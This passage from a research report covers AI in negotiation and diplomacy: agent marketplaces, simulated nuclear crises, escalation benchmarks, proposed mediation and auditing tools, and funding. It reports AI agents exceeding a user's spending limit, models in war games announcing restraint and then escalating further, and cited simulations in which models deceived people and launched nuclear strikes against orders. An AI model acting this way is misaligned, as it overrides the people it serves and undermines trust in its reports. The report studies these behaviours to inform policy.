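Anthropic also ran three versions of the market for research only, making four in total. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger agent brought its user about two more deals than the weaker one. Other people might otherwise have made some of those deals, since only one buyer could have each item, so the result does not show that better AI increases the total number of deals.

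The stronger agent also got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, a buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku did.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Among 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the goods and prices Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether an item sold or, once Anthropic allowed for higher asking prices, on its sale price. This seems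 to conflict with the MIT result on dominance, although a friendly market among colleagues may have made tough tactics less effective.

Other measurements of the advantage are smaller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail negotiations, buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were equally capable. It also describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a phone when its user wanted to spend $500. A skilled agent that ignores its government's instructions could do more harm to that government than a weak agent that follows them.

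The AI that scores higher on general tests is not always the better one for negotiating. Liang and Xu used models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that a model's maker predicted more reliably than its capability ranking which side would gain. The US and China would presumably each use a model from their own country, so neither could judge its position from published rankings alone.

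Both sides had AI in all of these comparisons, so they don't show what would happen if one government used AI and the other relied on people. The side with AI might not have the advantage. Yang and Nyarko cite studies in which people beat AI negotiators through trick instructions and persistence, and in which the AI conceded where a person would have held out.

If one side gained an advantage, the talks might be less likely to succeed. A rival that expects to be outmatched may refuse to negotiate through AI, or insist on terms that leave little to bargain over. The employees with Haiku accepted their losses because they did not know about them, but a government would look for such a disadvantage and might suspect one even where there was none.

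### Drafting words that both sides accept

AI can also help a whole group by drafting a text. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that, as Yang and Nyarko describe it, collected the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted statements for the group to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of a human mediator, and their views moved closer together.

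Later experiments have given AI other neutral roles. In one cited by Zhu and colleagues, an AI moderator made a multi-party negotiation seem fairer and more efficient to participants. In another, cited by Yang and Nyarko, raters judged an AI's choices about how to intervene in a dispute to be as good as or better than people's. The confidential go-between that improved the sale of a web domain had a larger role, because its text replaced a binding agreement if both sides accepted it.

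People who endorse a joint statement give up nothing, so their approval is not a deal and creates no gain to divide. A similar system might help the US and Chinese governments agree on a name for their dialogue, but it could just as easily produce a sentence that they interpret differently without realizing it until later.

### From paid volunteers to state negotiators

The volunteers in the chip game had little to lose, since the average bonus was $4.50 and a player who made no trades kept their original chips and the basic payment. A state that fails to reach a deal may face a faster AI race or a war. Those higher stakes could make officials more willing to take good advice, or more afraid of relying on it.

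The players also knew exactly what they wanted, because the researchers had told them what each chip was worth. A government's departments may disagree about how much an export control or an inspection is worth, and an AI delegate cannot search for good trades until someone settles the question. Trades in the chip game also happened as soon as both players agreed, so neither could break a promise afterwards. The game therefore tests whether AI helps people cope with private information and complicated choices, but not whether it helps them with a commitment problem.

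Behaviour that wastes money in a short game may be sensible in a long relationship. Zhu and colleagues point out that equal swaps can signal trustworthiness. That is of little use to strangers who trade for an hour, but may be more useful to American and Chinese officials, who meet for years. The other players in the chip game also didn't know when an offer came from an AI. Officials would probably know or suspect it, and might respond more warily.

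Diplomats are more experienced than most of the volunteers in these experiments and have expert staff, so AI may find fewer obvious mistakes to correct. But diplomats negotiate over far more issues than a few colours of chip, and today's models are much stronger than the ones tested. AI could therefore make more or less difference to diplomats than it did to the volunteers.

Officials may limit how much help they accept from AI, because they will have to answer for any bad concession they let a delegate make. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the delegate act unless its user objects within a set time. If great powers instead left every decision to their officials, the AI would act only as an advisor, which was the kind of help that players liked best but that raised their groups' gains least.

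## How do AI tools perform in diplomacy and simulated crises?

Officials and peace organisations have begun using AI to prepare for real negotiations, but the best-known projects have reported no measured effect on the talks. Researchers have far more data from simulated crises, in which AI models make decisions for states. Many of these simulations turned violent, though most gave the models little chance to make a deal.

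### Preparing for real talks

Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reported in 2025 that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had launched an interactive AI program to help shape negotiations over the war in Ukraine. The program, called "Strategic Headwinds", comes from CSIS's Futures Lab, which has Pentagon funding. It draws on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position to look for points on which they might agree.

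CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes work by the same lab. The researchers gave commercial language models the full text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, along with 79 news articles about possible talks. They asked the models what past agreements had in common, then what Russia and Ukraine each wanted and what might obstruct a deal, and finally for draft agreements.

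The least ambitious draft called for a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, but left out security guarantees and competing claims to territory. The most ambitious included a mutual defence pact between Russia and Ukraine. When the researchers asked for terms closer to Ukraine's interests, the draft kept Ukraine non-aligned but left it free to join NATO later. CSIS could not see how to reconcile those terms. The output covered broad themes well but gave little detail on how to monitor and verify an agreement.

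These drafts show what a deal might contain, but not whether both sides would prefer it to fighting. Even the least ambitious one required Russia to leave Ukraine, and the researchers had no way to test whether Moscow would accept that. News articles report what governments demand in public, which may be far from the least they would accept. Neither account names a negotiator who has used the lab's work.

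Kirill Dmitriev, a special representative of Russian President Vladimir Putin, has described using AI himself. He said in November 2026 that it helps in preparing for international negotiations, according to Vedomosti's *Дмитриев* (2026). APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) ("AI helps formulate the Russian position in diplomatic negotiations") quotes him at greater length. He explained that one can ask a model to draft an agreement, then ask how to make the draft better reflect Russia's position and resolve its concerns.

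24 Kanal's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026) ("Putin's negotiator Dmitriev says he consults AI on a peace deal") reported that Dmitriev uses AI to analyse draft peace agreements with Ukraine. He did not say which model he uses. One question he described is about getting better terms for Russia, which might make a deal more or less likely depending on how much Ukraine can concede.

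Other tools serve people who are not taking part in negotiations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) describes Akord.ai, a chatbot that draws on 1,500 documents about Sudan, especially past peace agreements. Conflict Dynamics International built it to help young Sudanese who lacked access to practical guidance on negotiating. The chatbot also suggests political processes and ways of governing.

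The chatbot's suggestions reflect its maker's preference for sharing power among the warring parties. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese peace talks, told the Bureau that groups fighting for a place at the table helped to cause the conflict. The chatbot also tended to recommend approaches that had failed before, and gave shallow answers when asked why they had failed. Any system that learns from signed agreements risks recommending failed approaches, because a treaty's text does not show whether the parties kept it.

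Project Didi, an Israeli start-up, tries to identify when both sides of a conflict might accept a deal. It began with a model of the language used before Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement, and now looks for shifts in Israeli and Palestinian news coverage. In December 2024, the Bureau reported that only the Israeli part was in use, because language models handled Hebrew better than Arabic and less data was available from Palestinian media. Analysing Israeli coverage alone cannot show whether both sides are ready for a deal.

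More evidence on how diplomats use AI may come soon. The AI Negotiation Forum surveyed practitioners in October and November 2026 and plans to discuss AI's role in negotiation and diplomacy at an online meeting on 10 January 2027. A survey can show how many negotiators use AI and what they think of it, but not whether it helps them reach better agreements.

### The first simulated wars

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. In each game, copies of one language model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They chose among 27 actions, from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Some games started calmly, and others started with an invasion or a cyberattack.

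All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and they tended to build up arms. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive and the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. That training helps make commercial chatbots polite and cautious, so GPT-4-Base was not typical of the models an official would use.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models also failed to respond to meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious fault in an adviser that has to judge a rival's resolve.

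### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London then tested more capable models in longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. They acted as the leaders of two nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

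On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's action, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides acted at the same time. The models chose from about 30 options described in words, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these on a scale the models did not see, where 0 meant returning to the starting positions, 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

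At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, when random events pushed its already extreme actions to the top of the scale.

| Model | How often it used tactical nuclear weapons | Average error in predicting its rival, without a deadline | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
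|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 85 points | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 97 points | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 149 points | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The last two columns leave out games between copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 played passively when a game could run for 40 turns, but ruthlessly when it was about to lose at a known deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

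### Judging a rival's resolve

Outside the deadline games, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average. That error is larger than the gap between major conventional operations and nuclear signalling, but smaller than the gap between nuclear signalling and a demonstration explosion, which scored 250. Claude could therefore predict roughly how far a rival would go, but might miss whether it would bring in nuclear weapons.

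The most damaging errors came near deadlines. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a far more serious threat and won. Gemini lost twice after citing GPT-5.2's record of restraint. Before one of those losses, it noted that the pattern might conceal a real attack, but still predicted something milder.

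In the earlier example of a gamble on a rival's strength, the only mistake that led to war was taking a strong rival for a weak one. Claude and Gemini similarly underestimated GPT-5.2's resolve. They had read its past behaviour correctly, but that behaviour came from turns when it still had time to recover. A government that had tolerated years of slow decline in an AI race might also react very differently if it thought its rival was months from a decisive strategic advantage.

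### Promises when little is at stake

Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announcements a little under three quarters of the time, and Gemini's about half the time. Claude's announcements were less reliable at higher stakes. When it chose a mild action, it had announced that action 84% of the time, but when it chose one scoring between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

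That pattern is a warning for states that plan to build trust through small agreements. If a party keeps its word only when breaking it would gain little, its record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that it will keep a large one. GPT-5.2's behaviour near deadlines fits another part of the theory, which is that a player on its last turn has no later punishment to fear, like B in the second period of the earlier example.

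Threats were not very effective either. The opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action and 18% of the time after the use of tactical weapons. Two copies of Claude rated each other's threats as credible but reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, perhaps because each still saw escalation as the way to win.

These results show how honest the models were in a contest that rewards surprise. The announcements were not binding, and according to the paper's detailed account, each side saw its rival's announcement only after both had acted. The models never signed an agreement, so the games cannot show whether they would have kept one.

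### Why no one made a deal

Eight of the options in Payne's games were concessions, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in.

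The scoring explains at least part of it. Each turn, the side that escalated more generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and the other side lost the same amount. A large enough lead ended the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but did not reduce the territory at stake.

In the earlier examples of war, both states gained by settling because fighting was harmful. Payne's rules nearly removed that reason to settle, so a model that refused to concede may have understood the game well. The refusal is still some evidence of a deeper tendency, because GPT-5.2 often passed up chances to win yet never tried even a symbolic concession.

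Tests that limit models to a fixed list of responses can also miss deals the models might propose. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios, each with two or three responses to choose from. In one scenario, a country wants to overturn a border treaty because the land contains valuable resources. It can accept the existing border or send in troops to get a better one. A bargaining theorist would look for a way to share the income from the resources, but the models could not propose that.

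When the benchmark offered an agreement, each model recommended cooperation in more than 75% of scenarios for every major power the researchers examined. But the scenarios already described the deal, so a model only had to accept it. CSIS's work tested the models' ability to draft deals, but no one on either side had to accept them. An AI delegate would need both skills, along with some idea of what the other side wanted.

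### The same model, different advice

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models gave different advice to different countries. When the choice was between using force and not using it, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smaller Llama 3.1 model and Qwen2 each recommended force more than half the time to the United States and Britain. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The researchers suggest that the models may have absorbed ideas about different political systems from their training data. A bias toward the developer's country would not obviously explain the pattern, because Qwen2 comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

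If American and Chinese officials consulted the same model about the same crisis, the Americans might get bold advice and the Chinese cautious advice. Following that advice might avoid a war, but to China's disadvantage. Once China discovered the pattern, it would stop using the model or correct for it, and if both governments received bold advice, they could end up fighting.

Small changes in the options also affected the models' choices. When Gemini could threaten force instead of using it, it chose the threat most of the time. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it cannot show which model gives the best advice. The researchers tested the seven models only in English, and all seven are now old. The benchmark's more lasting lesson is that a government should test its AI adviser by swapping the countries' names in a scenario and checking whether the advice changes.

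Benjamin Jensen, who directs the Futures Lab, also told Michigan Public that one system treated "deterrence" in the Arctic as a law enforcement matter and generated speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

### Turning down the aggression

Elbaum and Panter tried to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They repeated the calm version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variation ten times. They scored a peaceful action as −2 and a nuclear one as up to 60.

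One change was to "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Another was a short addition to the prompt. In the most successful version, the model had to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it chose an action.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
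| Prompt to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%, so asking the model to apply an idea seems to have worked better than telling it about one. The countries became more hostile over the 14 days in every version, but the score on the last day was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt, compared with 11.1 without it.

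Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that some of the alarming behaviour depends on settings that any user can change, but it had too few runs to show that the problem is solved. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten original runs to zero. But ten runs without a nuclear action are statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 26% per run. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such runs.

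The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Restraint can lead to defeat, as it did for GPT-5.2 in Payne's games. In the earlier gamble, where B was weak with probability 0.6, an adviser that always urged caution would remove a 40% risk of war but reduce A's expected share from 0.6 to 0.5. Many people would welcome that trade, but A's government might replace the adviser.

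### A comparison with students

Payne's games included no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have done better under the same rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with graduate students who had played four crisis exercises at American universities. The exercises covered the Middle East, the Arctic, a wildfire, and a dispute involving the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students acted for one government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action each round.

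In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is close to chance. Players had three to six options for each decision, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues see the decline as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people, but there may be a simpler reason. Their published prompt asks for both rounds' decisions in a single answer, so the models apparently had to plan the second round without knowing the results of the first. The students discussed those results before choosing again. The prompt also had one model decide for every government at once, so no side had any private information to protect.

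The models' explanations were consistently mild. About a third focused mainly on stability and de-escalation, yet every model chose significantly harsher actions in the second round than in the first. An official who read only these explanations could underestimate how aggressive the recommended actions were.

An AI tool could match the students and still be wrong. The study does not report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, or how experienced diplomats would have played.

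### What a game can tell a leader's advisers

Simulations are better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out. A single game can show that a failure is possible, but researchers may miss a failure if they don't try the scenario that triggers it. GPT-5.2, for example, would have looked safe if researchers had tested it only without deadlines. Simulations can also help officials imagine what might happen, as long as officials don't assume that an outcome is as likely in the real world as it is in the game.

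Payne's models also acted alone as leaders, whereas a president who uses AI as an adviser can question its suggestions, ask for another option or do nothing. In the trading experiments, people changed or ignored much of the AI's advice. Officials might likewise reject a reckless suggestion, or they might trust the system too much and stop looking for alternatives. A game played entirely by AI cannot show which is more likely.

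There is little public research on this. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Five of these, including the two 2024 studies, dealt with real-world settings, and the other seven used games such as *Diplomacy*.

That count is too low because it leaves out papers by Payne, by Jensen and colleagues, and by Elbaum and Panter, all of which appeared before the search ended. Even with such papers added, the count would be a tiny share of the total. Governments may also have run tests in secret, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge.

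The gaps they identify include much of what matters for bargaining. Researchers rarely test whether an agreement lasts, how an early concession affects later ones, or whether the negotiators come to trust each other. They also lack a shared public collection of real diplomatic exchanges to test models on, because governments keep the most useful records secret. Few studies examine rare but catastrophic errors.

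Pozniak and Sania add that rivals could exploit weaknesses in a government's system, and that allies who buy from the same company might all make the same mistake at once. A rival could find some of those weaknesses by running its own simulations. If Beijing knew which model Washington used for advice, it could test thousands of imaginary offers on a copy and learn which ones the model tended to recommend accepting.

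## What do researchers propose to build and test next?

Few people have tested AI for foreign policy, but several research programmes aim to build tools that negotiators could use. These programmes spend most of their money on helping AI agents deal safely with one another and little on bargaining between states.

### Two agendas from 2020

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a new field that would study how AI can help people and machines find arrangements that benefit them all. Most of the group worked at the AI company DeepMind. They wrote that cooperation requires understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Their discussion of commitment cites Fearon and Powell on the causes of conflict and mentions indivisible stakes only in a footnote.

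In the earlier race example, neither state would slow down alone, though both would gain by slowing together. Dafoe and colleagues suggest a conditional commitment for such cases, in which A binds itself to slow down if and only if B does. If B raced, A would race too, so B could no longer gain by racing while A held back. If slowing together removed the accident risk and left A's chance of winning at 0.6, B would get 0.4 by slowing down and 0.27 by racing.

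Conditional commitments are harder to build than simple ones because they have to track what someone else does. In one real attempt, a compact among American states, each member promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same. Two governments could similarly pass laws limiting AI that take effect only once both have passed, though either could later repeal its own.

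Dafoe and colleagues mentioned disarmament and nuclear war to show how much cooperation matters, but did not expect the field to start with them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a vast scale, also published an agenda in 2020. The agenda applied Fearon's account of war to conflict between advanced AI systems. In one example, two countries trust the same war simulator and give a disputed territory to whoever wins a single simulated war. This is a version of Powell's lottery, so the loser could still attack afterwards.

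The Center also worried that a government might commit too early, rushing to bind its AI to a threat before its rival could do the same. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and one can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. If both do this at once, they crash. Monitoring might expose a government's plan in time, but it could also make the plan more tempting, because the commitment works only if the rival sees it.

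Later research looked for ways to make a failed negotiation less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies AI delegates that can read each other's programs and renegotiate if their demands clash. Suppose two sides could agree on an 80:20, 50:50 or 20:80 split, and conflict would leave both with nothing. Any of these deals would give each side at least 20%. Under the paper's assumptions, each side would want its delegate to renegotiate at least far enough to secure that much, so a clash would leave each with 20% or more, though renegotiation guarantees only the 20%.

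The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI systems unwisely rule out such improvements. A more basic obstacle for governments is that a rival that can read a delegate's program may also learn how to exploit it.

### The case for building tools early

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people should speed up the AI applications that reduce risk instead of waiting for companies to build them. Its examples include software that negotiates, verifies treaties or forecasts new technology. A speedup of even a few months could matter if it meant that a way to verify an agreement arrived before the dangerous system the agreement was meant to control.

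Forethought suggests collecting training data, writing tests that developers can aim for, and persuading companies and governments to set aside computing power. Anyone can start on much of this alone, whereas slowing down dangerous AI may require broad agreement. Forethought thinks perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be doing this work, and eventually more than half.

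80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, draws heavily on Forethought's article in its profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, but is more cautious. It found only a handful of projects and would like perhaps a few hundred more people to join them. It considers the objection that companies will build these tools anyway, because people will pay for them, but replies that the tools may come too late. For example, scientists had proved the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic.

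That answer is stronger for diplomacy than for most other uses, because a system for bargaining over an AI race might have only two customers, while a company can sell thousands of businesses an AI that negotiates contracts.

### What Forethought thinks is feasible

Forethought's 2026 sketches describe six tools, roughly in order of how achievable they seem. One, besides the confidential mediator discussed earlier, is an AI arbitrator. The parties would first confirm that the system had interpreted their agreement correctly. If they later had a dispute, it would collect records, take each side's account in private, simulate a debate between reasonable views and publish a reasoned ruling. It could also release money that the parties had set aside. A party that disagreed with the ruling could pay a small fee for a closer look, or a larger one for human auditors.

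Forethought believes current language models can do basic versions of all this except moving the money. But they may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, and they struggle with conflicting digital evidence about physical events. That would be a serious weakness if the US and China asked an AI arbitrator whether an AI incident was an accident or an attack. A government that loses may also ignore the ruling, whereas a business can ask a court to enforce one.

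The last proposal is confidential monitoring, in which two organisations would hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would read one side's data, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, and report its conclusions to both sides. It would also report how complete its access had been and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The data would then be deleted from its servers.

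The main difficulty is that an organisation could feed the auditor false data, perhaps with the help of its own AI. Forethought suggests starting with a prototype that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one. Law firms might be early customers, using it to confirm that an opponent withheld only privileged documents. A government could fake far more than a law firm's opponent, so success in legal cases would not show that the auditor was ready for an arms agreement.

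A delegate or mediator must also learn what each party wants. Forethought proposes AI interviews and, with consent, software that infers a person's principles from emails and other writing. For a government, the system could interview each ministry separately and show where they disagreed, for example about the value of chip exports. The result would be extremely sensitive because it would amount to a written record of the worst deal the government would accept.

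### A call for AI researchers to join arms control

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also focuses mainly on verifying an AI agreement. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, presented the paper at a leading machine learning conference. They argue that arms control experts cannot solve the technical problems of military AI alone.

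Researchers compare AI with the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty with the United States banned. The SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No similar measurement can yet show whether an AI model will escalate a conflict.

This creates an unusual commitment problem. In simulations that Fujimoto and Benz cite, AI models deceived people and launched nuclear strikes against orders. A government that relied on such a model might break an agreement it sincerely intended to keep. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might therefore want its adversary to keep humans in control of its weapons. Trump and Xi reached a similar understanding in November, according to Bessent.

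They ask for research in three areas:

- tools to verify the risks of military AI, including experiments on whether limits on computing power would reduce specific dangers
- ways for adversaries to cooperate, such as simulated talks among several countries and expert networks that include AI systems
- methods for detecting a gradual loss of human control over military decisions

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better guide to risk in military AI than in AI generally. If experiments confirmed this, governments could measure computing power to help gauge the risk from military AI.

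Fujimoto and Benz accept that arms control has serious critics. Openness can expose a country's weaknesses, and some scholars think treaties can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system, partly because the same research can serve medicine or war, and military AI may be even harder to verify. They reply that these obstacles make the work more urgent. Urgency is a good reason to look for a solution, but it is not evidence that one exists. For now, they recommend talks and smaller steps to build confidence.

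### Who is paying for the work

The largest relevant programme is *Scaling Trust*, which has nearly £50 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. It aims to help AI agents negotiate and verify agreements securely for their users. In the programme's Arena, teams will compete to show how well their agents do this. ARIA set aside up to £10 million to build the Arena, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA first planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

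Another major funder is the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that grew out of the field Dafoe and colleagues proposed. It began with a $15 million grant, according to the reference entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*. In June 2026, it and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The table also includes smaller grants from the foundation's published lists (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024, 2025).

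| Project | Amount | What the money is for | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | nearly £50 million | secure negotiation and verification by AI agents | Arena due in early 2027 |
| Joint call on interacting AI agents | up to $10 million | testing, understanding and controlling groups of agents | awards were due in autumn 2026 |
| Universities of Washington and California, Berkeley | $450,000 | tests of negotiation and deception in language models | 2023 to 2025 |
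| Harvard University | $213,707 | AI help for negotiators in humanitarian crises | 2024 to 2027 |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 Swedish kronor | measuring how well AI can coerce | 2025 to 2026 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 Swedish kronor | a study of AI agents and international security | 2025 |

The Harvard project comes closest to helping people bargain during a conflict. It uses AI to extract important facts from negotiation case files and suggest how coalitions might form, and the researchers plan to test it with frontline negotiators. It is the only one of the 17 grants in the two lists that would give human negotiators such a tool.

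The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund more work on bargaining tools. Its call for proposals, *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, names armed conflict as a suitable subject. But the foundation does not mark this area as a high priority, as it does research on the cooperativeness of AI systems themselves. It also complains of receiving many applications outside its scope. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also seeks early prototypes, including AI that helps people negotiate.

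The examples in ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), are mostly commercial. In one, a delivery van's agent pays residents' agents for the van's pollution. In another, a borrower gets proof that a lender has deleted their financial history. Proof of deletion would also be valuable to governments that use a confidential intermediary. In February 2026, ARIA dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core research area, although it is the subject most directly concerned with why bargaining fails.

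Most published results are still about AI agents. An earlier foundation grant of $134,175 paid for a contest that tested agents on bargaining and commitment, among other skills. It drew 672 entries from 117 teams. A researcher interviewed in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* says that negotiation between agents is "now surprisingly feasible" and expects it to help with supply chains and very small markets. Neither the contest nor the interview shows how agents would perform if a rival government tried to corrupt them.

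### Helping the wrong people to agree

Better bargaining tools could also help cartels and coup plotters, whose failure to cooperate protects everyone else. Companies in a cartel often cheat because they do not trust each other, and plotters may give themselves away by approaching the wrong person. If a coup needs 20 officers and each approach carries a 5% risk of exposure, the plotters have a 64% chance of being discovered before they have recruited everyone. A confidential go-between that revealed names only after 20 officers had agreed could remove much of that risk.

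Forethought takes this objection seriously and calls for "defence-favoured" designs, which would do more to protect society than to endanger it. It sees little potential for misuse in open tools that help a group discuss a decision, or in widely available software that shows how someone could abuse a constitution or company charter. It also argues that someone will build coordination tools anyway, so careful people should influence them early. But it does not yet know which designs are best and has found no convincing analysis by anyone else.

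This reply is weakest for confidential tools, which rival governments need most. Developers could restrict a mediator to a few approved governments, but that may conflict with earning trust by making it open source. Participants at a 2025 retreat wanted important government tools to be open source, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation* (2025). If the code were open, Washington and Beijing could inspect a mediator, but conspirators could also run a copy.

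80,000 Hours guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon and recommends giving many groups access so that none gains a dangerous advantage. Broad access may be enough for everyday uses, but a single successful coup could do lasting damage.

Approved users can cause harm as well. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some groups cooperate by excluding others, and a deal between the United States and China to control advanced AI might look like a cartel to every other country. Tools for making commitments can also make threats as credible as promises. Forethought fears that rivals might race to extort each other. The Uppsala project is trying to measure this risk, since some abilities that help an AI coerce also help it cooperate.

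### Pilots that diplomats might trust

Even people who work on these tools doubt that politicians will use them well. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports on a July 2026 workshop in Seoul where 57 participants voted on 33 statements. The prediction with the most support was that few of today's tools would hold up in real politics. Participants also noted that AI becomes less useful when people want opposing things, as rivals in talks usually do.

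Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt AI slowly, and it suggests a trial for arbitration. An AI would receive the same evidence as a human arbitrator and reach its own decision, but only the human's decision would count. American and Chinese officials could run a similar trial with their new incident channel. To avoid revealing real secrets, they could invent a series of accidents and attacks. They would then give an AI system the reports each government would have and compare its conclusions with what happened in each scenario.

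The officials would need many cases, because even if the system made no serious mistake in 100 of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. They would also have to let people from each side try to fool it.

Researchers could also test AI on old negotiations. They could give a model the papers that each side held in 1963, before the partial ban on nuclear tests, and ask it to find a deal. But if the model's training data included the treaty, it might just reproduce the terms. Disputes that never became public would make better tests, if governments would release the records to a trusted laboratory.

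A Japanese political party, Team Mirai, has a simpler safeguard that diplomats could copy. When a citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, the party receives the AI's summary only after the citizen confirms that it is accurate. A minister could likewise approve an AI delegate's account of the government's aims before talks began. The party still puts divisive questions to a vote rather than relying on AI to settle them.

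### Which causes get the most attention?

Private information gets the most attention, while indivisible stakes get hardly any.

| Cause of failure | Main projects and proposals | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | confidential mediators, AI auditors, interviews, secure negotiation between agents | protection against a hostile state, and a reason to be honest |
| Shared uncertainty | AI forecasting tools | forecasts that rival governments make together |
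| Commitment problems | conditional commitments, renegotiation between delegates, treaty verification | promises that survive a large power shift |
| Indivisible stakes | general tools that search for trades | claims to status or sacred values |

Private information may attract more work partly because computer scientists already know how to encrypt data and search through many possible deals. Businesses need the same tools, so the research also has other sources of funding.

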